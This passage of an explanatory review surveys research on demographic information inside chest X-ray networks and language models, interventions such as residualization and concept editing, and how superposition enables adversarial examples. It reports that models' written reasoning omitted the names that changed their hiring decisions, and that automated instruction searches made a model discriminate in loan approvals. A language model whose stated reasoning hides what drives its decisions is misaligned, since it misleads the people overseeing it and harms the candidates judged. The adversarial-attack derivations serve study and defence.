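The training algorithm that did best in the outside tests was DANN, in which a second network tries to identify the patient's group from the hidden layer and the main network learns to defeat it. It isn't clear that DANN works by hiding the group, however. When Parikh and colleagues applied it to CheXpert, probes still recovered patients' sex with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.98 after ordinary training, although the gaps in error rates were small. (Their probes included nonlinear ones, whereas those in the 3,456-network study were linear.)

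Wang and colleagues reduced demographic encoding without using demographic labels, by rotating, shearing, shrinking and warping the training images. This made race, age and sex harder to predict from the hidden layer. Disparities in error rate fell by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. This fits the correlations above, but distorting the images changes much else about what a network learns, so the reduced encoding may not have caused the smaller disparities.

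### A foundation model and three radiologists

A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of data to learn features useful for many tasks. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a foundation model trained on the Boston X-rays and their written reports without diagnostic labels.

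Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging judged patients' sex, age and race from 480 X-rays balanced by those attributes, using the image alone. A linear probe on CheXzero's hidden layer scored an AUC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than guessing on race. The probe had been trained on labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task, so the test doesn't show how well people could learn to do it.

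In a separate comparison of diagnoses on 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was as accurate as three radiologists, or better, at detecting three findings, but its rate of missed disease differed more between patient groups than theirs did. Some of these groups must have been small. About 5% of all CheXpert images show Black patients. At that rate, about 36 of the 666 would, and only a fraction of those would show any particular finding.

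The paper suggests that CheXzero's demographic encoding might cause its underdiagnosis of some groups. The radiologists' results are consistent with this, since the radiologists were poor at identifying race from X-rays and also had smaller gaps between groups. But CheXzero differs from a radiologist in many other ways that could also explain its larger gaps. A better test is to remove race information from the hidden layer and see whether the gaps change.

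### Removing one attribute at a time

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 230,697 Boston X-rays from 60,518 patients. They examined 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 medical conditions taken from hospital records. Their main analysis used six foundation models that were not trained on the Boston data. They added three others, including CheXzero, for some comparisons.

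Their method is called residualization, and it has four steps:

1. Run every X-ray through the frozen model and keep the activation vector from its final layer.
2. Choose an attribute $a$, such as heart failure, and fit a linear regression that predicts each entry of the vector from that attribute alone.
3. Subtract the predictions $\hat X(a)$ from the vectors, leaving $\tilde X = X - \hat X(a)$.
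4. Train a new linear classifier for the finding on $\tilde X$, and compare its AUC with that of a classifier trained on the original $X$.

For a yes-or-no attribute, the regression's prediction is essentially the average vector of the patient's group. Suppose patients with heart failure average (5, 2) and patients without it average (3, 2). After the subtraction, the vector (6, 3) from a patient with heart failure becomes (1, 1), and so does the vector (4, 3) from a patient without it. The subtraction removes the average difference between the groups, so the classifier's AUC will fall if detecting edema depended on that difference.

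Kim and colleagues averaged the fall in AUC over ten findings and six models:

| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Strength of association with the findings | Fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.24 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.38 | 0.018 |
| Anemia | 0.672 | 0.28 | 0.009 |

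The models encoded sex more strongly than heart failure, but removing sex made almost no difference to the diagnoses. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding predicted the effect of removing the attribute much better than the strength of its encoding did. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio. For example, if half of the patients with heart failure have edema (odds of 1) and a quarter of the others do (odds of 1/3), the odds ratio is 3. The third column gives the average absolute value of its natural logarithm. Across all 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model, this absolute value accounted for about half of the variation in how far the AUC fell.

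That makes medical sense. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and push fluid into the lungs, so its signs on an X-ray are often the same findings the classifier detects. The classifier relied most on an attribute that is relevant to the answer, and this use caused no obvious harm.

Kim and colleagues measured harm as gaps in AUC between subgroups. The difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUC averaged 0.069 across the nine models. In the six main models, removing race narrowed this gap only from 0.071 to 0.070, and removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered AUC by 0.026 and did not narrow the gaps between sexes or age groups. Similarly, CheXzero's race gap was 0.059 and fell by only 0.0013 when they removed race.

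Kim and colleagues emphasise that the race gap is 30 to 75 times as large as the fall in AUC. This ratio is hard to interpret and is much weaker evidence than the removal experiment. The gap is a difference between groups, while the fall is a difference between two classifiers tested on everyone. The gap is also partly noise. With four groups, some of them small, the highest AUC will exceed the lowest by chance even if the model is equally good for all of them. Averaged over the findings, the groups' AUCs were nearly equal, between 0.752 and 0.767.

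#### The limit to linear use

Residualization removes only what a linear regression can predict. Suppose one number in the hidden layer is always 0 for one group and either −1 or 1, equally often, for the other. Both groups average 0, so residualization leaves the number unchanged, but a model that computes its absolute value can separate the groups perfectly. Kim and colleagues checked for such traces and found that a small nonlinear network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91 after residualization.

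A linear classifier can't exploit most of that information, so the results hold for the setup they tested. They also removed five attributes with a nonlinear method. The order of importance stayed the same, with heart failure and age at the top and sex and race at the bottom, although removing sex and race now had a small effect. A model trained further for a particular hospital might learn to use the information that linear removal leaves behind.

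A small fall in AUC also doesn't prove that the original classifier ignored race, because the new classifier trained in step 4 can learn to use substitutes for the removed information.

### How removing group information can create bias

Parikh and colleagues argue that making a hidden layer look the same for every group can create bias, even though it might seem to stop the model from treating groups differently. They distinguish two versions of this goal. *Marginal invariance* means that the layer's activation vectors have the same distribution in every group. *Class-conditional invariance* means that they have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true label. For example, the distribution for sick women would match that for sick men, and the distribution for healthy women would match that for healthy men.

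Marginal invariance forces the model to give positive answers equally often in every group, since its answers depend only on the hidden layer. This causes trouble when the groups differ in how often the right answer is positive. Write $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ for these true rates, $e_0$ and $e_1$ for the model's error rates in the two groups, and $q$ for the share of positive answers that it gives in both. In each group the share of errors must be at least the difference between $q$ and the true rate. Adding the two groups together gives

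$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; |q-\pi_0| + |q-\pi_1| \;\ge\; |\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

Parikh and colleagues tested this on Dutch census records, where the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation. To exaggerate the difference between the sexes, they removed half of the women with such jobs, which left true rates of 20% for women and 62% for men. If a model must select the same share of each group, its error rates for women and men must add up to at least 42 percentage points. Suppose a model ranks everyone perfectly, and so could classify everyone correctly without this constraint, but has to select 40% of each group. Out of 100 women, it correctly selects the 20 with high-level jobs and wrongly selects 20 of the other 80. Out of 100 men, it selects 40 of the 62 with high-level jobs and misses 22. It therefore misses 35% of the qualifying men but none of the qualifying women, and wrongly selects 25%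 of the other women but none of the other men.

(The errors here are departures from the recorded labels. If the labels themselves reflect discrimination, someone might want a model to depart from them.)

Experiments showed the same effect. Parikh and colleagues measured the equalized-odds gap, which is zero when both groups have the same true and false positive rates. On the Dutch data, near-complete marginal invariance raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. On Adult, a US dataset for predicting incomes above $50,000, it raised the gap from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79. The gaps above were measured with a tuned cutoff for a positive prediction. With a cutoff of 0.5, the Dutch result held, but on Adult marginal invariance reduced the gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model hardly ever predicted a high income for anyone.

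Class-conditional invariance, if exact, guarantees that groups have equal true and false positive rates, while still allowing them to receive positive answers at different rates. On the Dutch data it kept the AUC at 0.89 with a gap of 0.03. The paper's figures for Adult are inconsistent, with a gap of 0.08 in the main results but 0.41 to 0.48 in the individual runs listed in an appendix. A drawback of class-conditional invariance in medicine is that, if one group tends to have more severe disease, the hidden layer has to represent patients of different severity in the same way, so the information about severity is lost.

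If a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same on the image, class-conditional invariance still holds, while marginal invariance does not. This could be a problem for any hospital that buys a model adjusted to another hospital's patients.

Marginal invariance worked better on chest X-rays. Parikh and colleagues again removed half of the women with the finding, then aligned the model's hidden-layer representations of men and women. The equalized-odds gap fell from 0.10 to 0.05 for edema and from 0.09 to 0.05 for cardiomegaly, while the AUC fell by only 0.01. But calibration got worse. For edema, the model now overestimated women's risk by 7 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 3.

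The prevalence of edema differed by only about 10 points between men and women, which helps explain the mild result. A classifier that misclassifies 20% of each group already has error rates that add up to 40 points, so the bound doesn't require any more error. The alignment was also incomplete, since probes could still recover sex with an AUC of about 0.62. A weaker setting of the same method left even smaller gaps, 0.02 for edema and 0.01 for cardiomegaly, so reducing the encoding helped up to a point, but reducing it further brought some of the gap back.

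### Why the studies disagree

Two studies that used the same Boston X-rays seem to contradict each other. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that networks that encoded race more strongly had larger race gaps, while Kim and colleagues (2026) found that removing race did not change the gap.

Part of the explanation is that the studies measured different gaps. Consider a network that scores patients from 0 to 100 and flags everyone above 50. In group A, two sick patients score 80 and 60, and two healthy ones score 40 and 20. Group B has the same signs of disease, but the network subtracts 15 points from everyone in it, so the sick patients score 65 and 45 and the healthy ones 25 and 5. The network misses one of the two sick patients in group B and none in group A. Every sick patient still scores above every healthy one, so the AUC is 1 in each group and 1 overall, and removing the 15-point penalty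 would not change it. By the AUC measures of Kim and colleagues, this network has no subgroup gap and does not depend on group membership, even though it misses that patient only because it uses group membership.

Real models are less extreme, but Kim and colleagues found larger gaps between groups at a fixed cutoff than in AUC. For age and race, the false positive rate differed by 0.14 to 0.17 between groups, while the AUC differed by 0.05 to 0.07. They used the AUC gaps to judge the effect of removing attributes, so their result doesn't rule out an effect on error rates.

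The studies also made different comparisons. A correlation across networks can arise because some training settings both reduce encoding and improve fairness, without one causing the other. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the vectors within a single model. Brown and colleagues only partly avoided it, because they deliberately changed the encoding but had to train a new network each time. Training a network to encode age less may also suppress signs of disease that are more common in older patients.

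The studies also differ in which parts of the networks they trained on diagnoses. Yang and colleagues and Brown and colleagues trained whole networks on diagnostic labels, so a shortcut could form in an early layer and reach the final layer mixed into what looks like evidence of disease. Kim and colleagues froze general-purpose models and trained only a linear classifier on top, so a shortcut had fewer places to form and they could remove it only at the last stage.

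These differences could explain the conflicting findings on race, but the findings on age are harder to reconcile. Kim and colleagues found that their classifiers used age, as AUC fell by 0.012 when they removed it, but removing it along with the two heart conditions did not narrow the age gap. Brown and colleagues found that age gaps followed the encoding of age when the training data were skewed, and Askari and Golnari found that erasure narrowed age gaps. A direct test would apply residualization to networks trained end to end, like those in the 2024 study, and compare error rates at a fixed cutoff before and after.

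## Biases that language models hold but do not show

Researchers usually test a language model for bias by giving it pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, and comparing the answers. The model passes if the approval rates match. But the different names produce different hidden states, and yes-or-no answers can hide the effect of that difference.

Suppose a model scores ten résumés from 51 to 60, one point apart, and a certain kind of name adds 3 points. With a cutoff of 50, all ten candidates get an interview with or without the bonus, so a test of the model's decisions finds no bias. With a cutoff of 57.5, three candidates get an interview without the bonus and six with it. The name has the same effect inside the model in both cases. A model can also pass the test because its later layers ignore the difference, or because another effect happens to cancel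 it.

### Résumés for a realistic employer

In 2025, several leading models passed simple tests of hiring bias as long as the prompt told them not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether this held under more realistic conditions. They took 111 real résumés of IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. The model had to decide whether to interview the candidate, answering yes or no. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness.

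They then added details that a real employer might supply: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from Meta's careers page. The table gives the results for four open models, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means that Black candidates got more interviews than White candidates with the same résumés.

| Model | Interview rate, plain prompt | Interview rate, Meta prompt | Racial gap, plain prompt | Racial gap, Meta prompt |
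|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% | 39.7% | 2.0 points | 11.6 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 85.6% | 53.5% | −0.7 points | 10.3 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.8% | 83.1% | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95.2% | 79.6% | 0.4 points | 2.1 points |

Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6.6 to 8.9 points with the same description. The gap could be larger under a single instruction, up to 15 points for Mistral.

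The two models with the largest gaps also became much more selective, which fits the cutoff example. When a model accepts nearly everyone, a small bonus for some names changes few decisions. But selectivity probably does not fully explain the larger gaps, because GPT-4o already rejected a quarter of candidates in the plain setting, where its gap was about 1 point. The gap grew to 6.6 points when the model's interview rate fell from 75% to 59%.

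Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Two of the four instructions explicitly warned against favouring disadvantaged groups, yet under the longer of these Mistral still invited 53% of Black candidates and 40% of White ones. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the bias, but the bias remained about as large when they deleted that language. They also found bias in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

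The later stages of training may explain this. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions and human preferences selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In field experiments, by contrast, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants. For the ten models that also had a version from before this training, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large after the training, and the penalty for disability was two and a half times as large.

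They also measured how much each attribute contributed to the hiring decision in each layer of one model, Olmo-3-32B. The training had made almost no difference in the early layers. By the last layer, it had shifted the contribution by 0.44 in favour of Black candidates, 0.27 in favour of women and 0.08 against disabled candidates, on their scale. But the average shift for disability over all layers slightly favoured disabled candidates, so the internal measure matches the hiring decisions only near the output.

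### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might reduce bias or at least expose it. When Karvonen and Marks asked for a sentence or two of reasoning in the Meta setting, the racial gap was 0.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.9 for GPT-4o. The gaps rose to between 4.6 and 7.8 points when they also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

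Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in these explanations. Karvonen and Marks then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's name, but its reasoning never mentioned demographics. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that experience in government IT was transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that the experience was mostly in government. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but chance alone would not consistently favour the same groups.

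*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions about gender stereotypes, in which the right answer is always that there isn't enough information to tell. Step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect on accuracy. It raised Llama-3 8B's share of right answers from 43% to 76% on one set, but lowered the share for QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, from 85% to 68% on another.

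Pearman and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states of three of the models. The probes predicted whether a model would choose the stereotyped answer, the opposite one or neither, and were accurate in most layers, with or without reasoning. They conclude that gender bias remains embedded in the hidden states. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the probes predicted the model's answer, which its hidden states should encode whether or not the answer is biased. The researchers acknowledge that leakage between the probes' training and test data may have inflated the scores.

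### Moving race and gender to a midpoint

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the bias by editing the hidden states with a method called affine concept editing. They found the directions for race and gender using a separate set of short, invented scenarios, so the résumés also tested whether the directions would carry over to new material. For each attribute, the method has four steps in every layer:

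1. Take the difference between the two groups' mean activation vectors.
2. Divide each entry of this difference by the entry's standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. Call this direction $u$.
3. Project the two group averages onto $u$ and take the midpoint, $b$.
4. When the model processes a résumé, shift each activation vector $v$ along $u$ until its projection equals $b$:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

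For example, suppose the average vectors are (6, 6, 3) for Black candidates and (0, 2, 3) for White ones. The difference is (6, 4, 0). If the standard deviation is 2 for the first entry and 1 for the second, the scaled difference is (3, 4, 0), and $u$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The two averages have projections of 8.4 and 1.6, so the midpoint is 5. A résumé with a Black-associated name produces (6, 8, 7), whose projection is 10. This is 5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts (3, 4, 0) and leaves (3, 4, 7). If the same résumé with a White-associated name produces (0, 0, 7), the edit adds (3, 4, 0) and gives the same vector.

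Plain concept erasure would set the projection to 0, which is below both groups' averages. In early trials, this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint is closer to the values later layers normally receive.

The edit leaves some trace of the group because the scaling in step 2 turns $u$ away from the original difference. In the example, the group averages still differ by (1.92, −1.44, 0) after the edit, so a probe might still distinguish the groups.

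The edit brought every gap in the four open models below 2.5 points, and most below 1 point. But these figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With the Meta description, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another, but its average gap was 0.7 points.

The edit reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Gemma-3 12B also became more lenient. In the Meta setting, it invited 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterward. A correction that affected only race would be unlikely to raise both groups above the higher of the two original rates. Mistral came closer to such a correction, going from 34% and 46% to about 33% for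 both groups.

Removing names from a résumé may not be enough to hide a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, stood in for Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory for White ones. The four open models favoured the Howard and Morehouse alumni by 2.4 to 7.6 points. The same edit reduced the gaps to at most 2.2 points. Its race direction came from scenarios that didn't involve these colleges, so the models had probably treated the college partly as a sign of race, though a college can also suggest other things, such as prestige.

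### An internal score for expertise

A model might also encode a judgement about a person, such as their competence, and demographics might affect that judgement. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) looked for this in three small open models. The paper's expertise direction is the difference between the mean vectors of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences typical of beginners. A prompt's expertise score is the projection of its last token's vector onto that direction.

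They first tested the direction by steering. Adding it made the models answer work questions in more complex language, and subtracting it made the language simpler. They then steered the models' decisions on the 111 résumés:

| Model | Hiring rate, steered towards novice | Hiring rate, no steering | Hiring rate, steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
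| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The expertise direction clearly influences hiring decisions, but it may not represent expertise specifically. The candidates Llama-3-8B rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted, and steering the model with a direction for collaboration or adaptability raised its hiring rate to 100%.

Fuentes and Mueller looked for demographic differences by taking 2,000 questions from 20 occupations and adding a line in which the user mentioned their gender, race or income. Gemma-2-2B produced higher expertise scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B produced high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, but the models gave simpler answers to users who described themselves as low-income. An ordinary test of the answers could have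 found that income bias.

It is unclear how reliable the hidden differences are. In the main text, Fuentes and Mueller report that race and gender affect the expertise scores, but in the caption of the figure showing those scores, they report no significant differences for either. The caption may refer only to reading level. An appendix partly supports the main text, showing substantial gaps between combinations of race and gender. In Gemma-2-9B, for instance, White men scored considerably lower than other groups.

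The résumé results provide less support for a hidden bias in these models, so the case for one rests on the work questions. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the internal signals differed between demographic groups even though hiring rates did not, but their appendix reports no significant differences in either the signals or the hiring rates. In Gemma-2-2B, the average expertise scores of the four groups ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07.

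### Race cues and stereotypes in many places

Karvonen and Marks used a single direction for race, but a model can pick up race from many kinds of cue. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) compared explicit labels with indirect cues in clinical notes, such as a patient's need for a Russian interpreter. They trained separate probes for the two kinds of cue in three open models and found the words closest to each probe's directions. The directions for explicit labels were close to words such as "Asian" and "African", while those for indirect cues were closer to places (Russia for White patients and Haiti for Black patients). The individual units that wrote to the two sets of directions overlapped only partly.

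Hu and colleagues asked three models to infer a patient's race from indirect cues alone. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed and amplified the activity of selected units. Doing this to units associated with explicit labels eliminated the most common wrong answer in all three models and produced the right answer in about 75% to 100% of those cases. Changing units associated with indirect cues had less effect, even though in Llama these had been more active than the label units.

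The success rates probably overstate how well this repairs the models. There were only three possible answers, and every patient in these cases was White, so suppressing one wrong answer would often lead to the right one. Two of the models also had few such errors to correct, 27 for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 for Mistral-7B. Stronger interventions made the models unstable. At the highest setting, 63% of Qwen's responses named none of the groups.

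A model can also show a stereotype in one language but not in another. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tested three models in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one example, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the grandson is struggling with the app. When asked who was uncomfortable with the phone, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish, but chose the grandfather in Dutch.

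They appended either the correct or the stereotyped answer to such stories and trained probes to tell the two versions apart. The probes worked best in the middle layers. They also estimated how much the model's answer would change if a layer's activation vector were replaced with one from a different version of the prompt. This effect was largest at the last layer, which was 36% to 53% of the network's depth beyond the layer where the probes worked best.

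Part of that separation may come from the methods. The last layer's vector is almost the finished answer, so replacing it should have a large effect whatever the subject. Since the stereotyped answer always contradicted the story, a probe could also succeed by detecting contradictions instead of stereotypes.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active for stereotyped answers, and removed them one at a time. Only 6% to 18% of the features had similar effects across languages, and none had similar effects across categories such as age and disability. Removing a feature could increase or reduce the measured bias. For disability, removals increased it on average in Llama with one autoencoder and reduced it in Gemma. A feature that is active during stereotyped answers may therefore promote or counteract the stereotype, and researchers can't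 tell which from its activity alone.

### Whether an unused difference is a bias

A sceptic could argue that encoding race and gender does not make these models biased. A model that writes a letter to an applicant has to encode the applicant's name, and names carry information about race and gender. If that information never affects a decision about the applicant, it doesn't make the decision less fair. Hu and colleagues similarly locate the problem in how a model uses such representations, not in their existence. Fuentes and Mueller, by contrast, count it as bias if race, gender or income affects a model's internal estimate of competence, even when the output stays the same.

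The size of a difference in a model's hidden states does not reliably predict how much it will affect the results. *The Dialect Tax* (2026), a study of nine open models, found that rewriting text in a dialect changed the hidden states in much the same way as adding generic noise, but could lead to worse results.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) used 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. Gemma-3 12B approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with White-associated names. Yet the average difference between the hidden states of the two groups grew from layer to layer, until it dropped sharply in the final one. The paper used steering experiments to test whether the network can use this difference. If adding a stronger version of it back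 into the hidden states changes decisions, the network must be able to use it.

Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and shifted the model's hidden states towards those for Black-associated names by adding a multiple of the difference between the two. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost every approval into a denial. Shifting applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had little effect on decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a one-sided bias that the model normally suppresses.

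An effect at 40 times the natural difference is weak evidence of an effect at the natural size, especially since the unedited model treated the two groups almost identically. Such a large edit may also disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with race. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number produced a smaller edit. A better control would have used edits of the same size.

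Steering with the difference from a later layer changed every decision at a multiple of only 10. The researchers take this as evidence that later layers amplify a decision-relevant signal, but the later difference was also larger to begin with. Results for other models were also mixed. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect was strongest for applicants with Black-associated names. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering made the output incoherent before it reliably changed decisions.

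To bring out the bias without changing the hidden states, another model searched for instructions that would make the approval rates diverge. Four searches each produced a gap in favour of White-associated names, the largest being 28 points. This shows that ordinary text can make the tested model discriminate, though the two largest gaps came from instructions that told it to consider the applicant's name. The other two gaps were 2 and 8 points.

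Steering did not reliably predict which group a model would favour. When Tripathy and Buckmann steered Gemma-3 12B towards Black-associated names, it denied mortgages, but in the résumé experiment the same model favoured Black candidates by 10 points. Although lending and hiring are different tasks, the comparison suggests caution about inferring a model's bias from its response to strong steering.

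The résumé experiment is stronger evidence against the sceptic's view. Editing out race and gender changed the open models' interview rates by less than 2 points with the plain prompt, but it removed most of the racial gaps that appeared with Meta's description. So a difference that hardly matters in one setting can affect decisions in another, without anyone tampering with the model. Karvonen and Marks found those gaps by making the prompts more realistic. Any employer could do the same before using a model to screen candidates, because it requires no access to the hidden states.

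## How features that share dimensions create adversarial weaknesses

The way a network's hidden layers store features can make it easy to fool, even if none of those features is biased. In a well-known case, an image classifier recognises a photograph of a panda, but calls it a gibbon after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to see. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Researchers have studied them for more than a decade and still disagree about why they exist.

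One explanation for adversarial weaknesses is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions overlap, so an attacker can change one feature by changing others.

### Why networks let features overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then rebuild them. Training penalized errors more heavily in the more important features. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero in 80% of the inputs, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions arranged like the points of a regular pentagon.

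Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap (cosine) is 0.31, and the overlap between non-neighbours is −0.81. If only feature 0 is active, with strength 1, the readouts of the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying a ReLU leaves 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0. This removes the false readings but makes the true one too low.

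This correction fails when certain features are active at the same time. For example, features 1 and 4 are both neighbours of feature 0. If each has strength 1, together they add 0.62 to the readout of feature 0, and 0.31 of that remains after the correction.

Such collisions are rare if the features are sparse, meaning each is usually zero. If each of the five is active in half of the inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in 81% of inputs. That falls to 8% if each is active in a tenth of the inputs. The network can then represent five features instead of two, but it makes errors on a small share of inputs.

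The nonlinear step is essential for separating features that share a dimension. Suppose a single number holds the strength of one feature minus the strength of another. When only one of them is active, applying a ReLU to the number recovers the first feature, and applying a ReLU to its negative recovers the second. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a purely linear readout would leave at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse the features are.

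Larger layers have room for far more features than a two-dimensional example suggests, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This room is useful in practice because networks can have more outputs than dimensions. ResNet-18 scores 1,000 image classes, almost twice the number of entries in its final vector, and Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens, over 30 times the length of its vectors. However, Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear" what carries over from their small networks to real ones.

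### How an attack uses the overlap

Suppose every feature direction has length 1. Projecting the activation vector $h$ onto the direction of feature $j$ then gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is the interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero, so the sum stays small. An attacker can make many features slightly active at once, in combinations that natural data never produce, and choose their signs so that the contributions add up.

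In the pentagon, where five features share two dimensions, a change of length 1 made only to feature 0 raises that feature's linear readout by 1. Spreading a change of the same length over all five features, in proportion to their overlaps with feature 0, raises the readout by √2.5, or about 1.58. For $M$ features spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the increase is √(M/d). With 100 features in 20 dimensions it is about 2.24, so sharing dimensions more than doubles the effect of the best attack on a feature. An attacker can use this method on features in any hidden layer as well as on the final answer.

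Elhage and colleagues tested their small networks with adversarial changes to the input, each up to a tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes.

For a classifier, the attacker's aim is to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the right one. Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best way to do this in a simple linear network. An encoder $W_e$ turns the input $x$ into a short hidden vector $h = W_e x$, and the score of each class $c$ is $w_c \cdot h$, where $w_c$ is that class's direction in the hidden layer. A change $\delta$ to the input raises the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ by

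$$(w_k - w_j)^{\top} W_e\,\delta$$

This is the projection of $\delta$ onto a fixed vector, multiplied by that vector's length. Among all changes of a given length, the most effective one therefore points along the fixed vector:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

To see what this means, take five classes and an input that lists the evidence for each. The right answer is the class with the most evidence. The hidden layer has two dimensions, and the class directions form the pentagon, with the encoder and the scores using the same directions. The best attack from class 0 to class 1 changes each class's evidence in proportion to its overlap with class 1 minus its overlap with class 0. For class 2, that is 0.31 − (−0.81) = 1.12. The whole attack is

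$$(-0.69,\; 0.69,\; 1.12,\; 0,\; -1.12)$$

The largest changes are to classes 2 and 4, which have nothing to do with the choice between 0 and 1. These changes account for 72% of the attack's squared length.

For the input (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0), class 0 scores 1 + 0.8 × 0.31 = 1.25 and class 1 scores 0.31 + 0.8 = 1.11, so the network correctly predicts class 0. Adding 0.2 of evidence for class 2 lowers class 0's score to 1.09 and raises class 1's to 1.17. The network then predicts class 1, although class 0 still has the most evidence.

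With five dimensions, the class directions could all be at right angles. Each class's score would then equal its own evidence, and the best attack would be (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0). This attack could change the answer only by giving class 1 more evidence than class 0, which would make 1 the right answer.

The pentagon network also makes mistakes without an attacker. It assigns the input (1, 0, 0.8, 0, 0) to class 1, even though the input has no evidence for that class, because the direction of class 1 lies between those of classes 0 and 2. Such a network is accurate only if mixtures like this are rare in its data.

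### Tests in networks with known features

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on this kind of task, with several pieces of evidence for each class. Because the right answer is a simple sum, they could recompute it after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the right answer did not.

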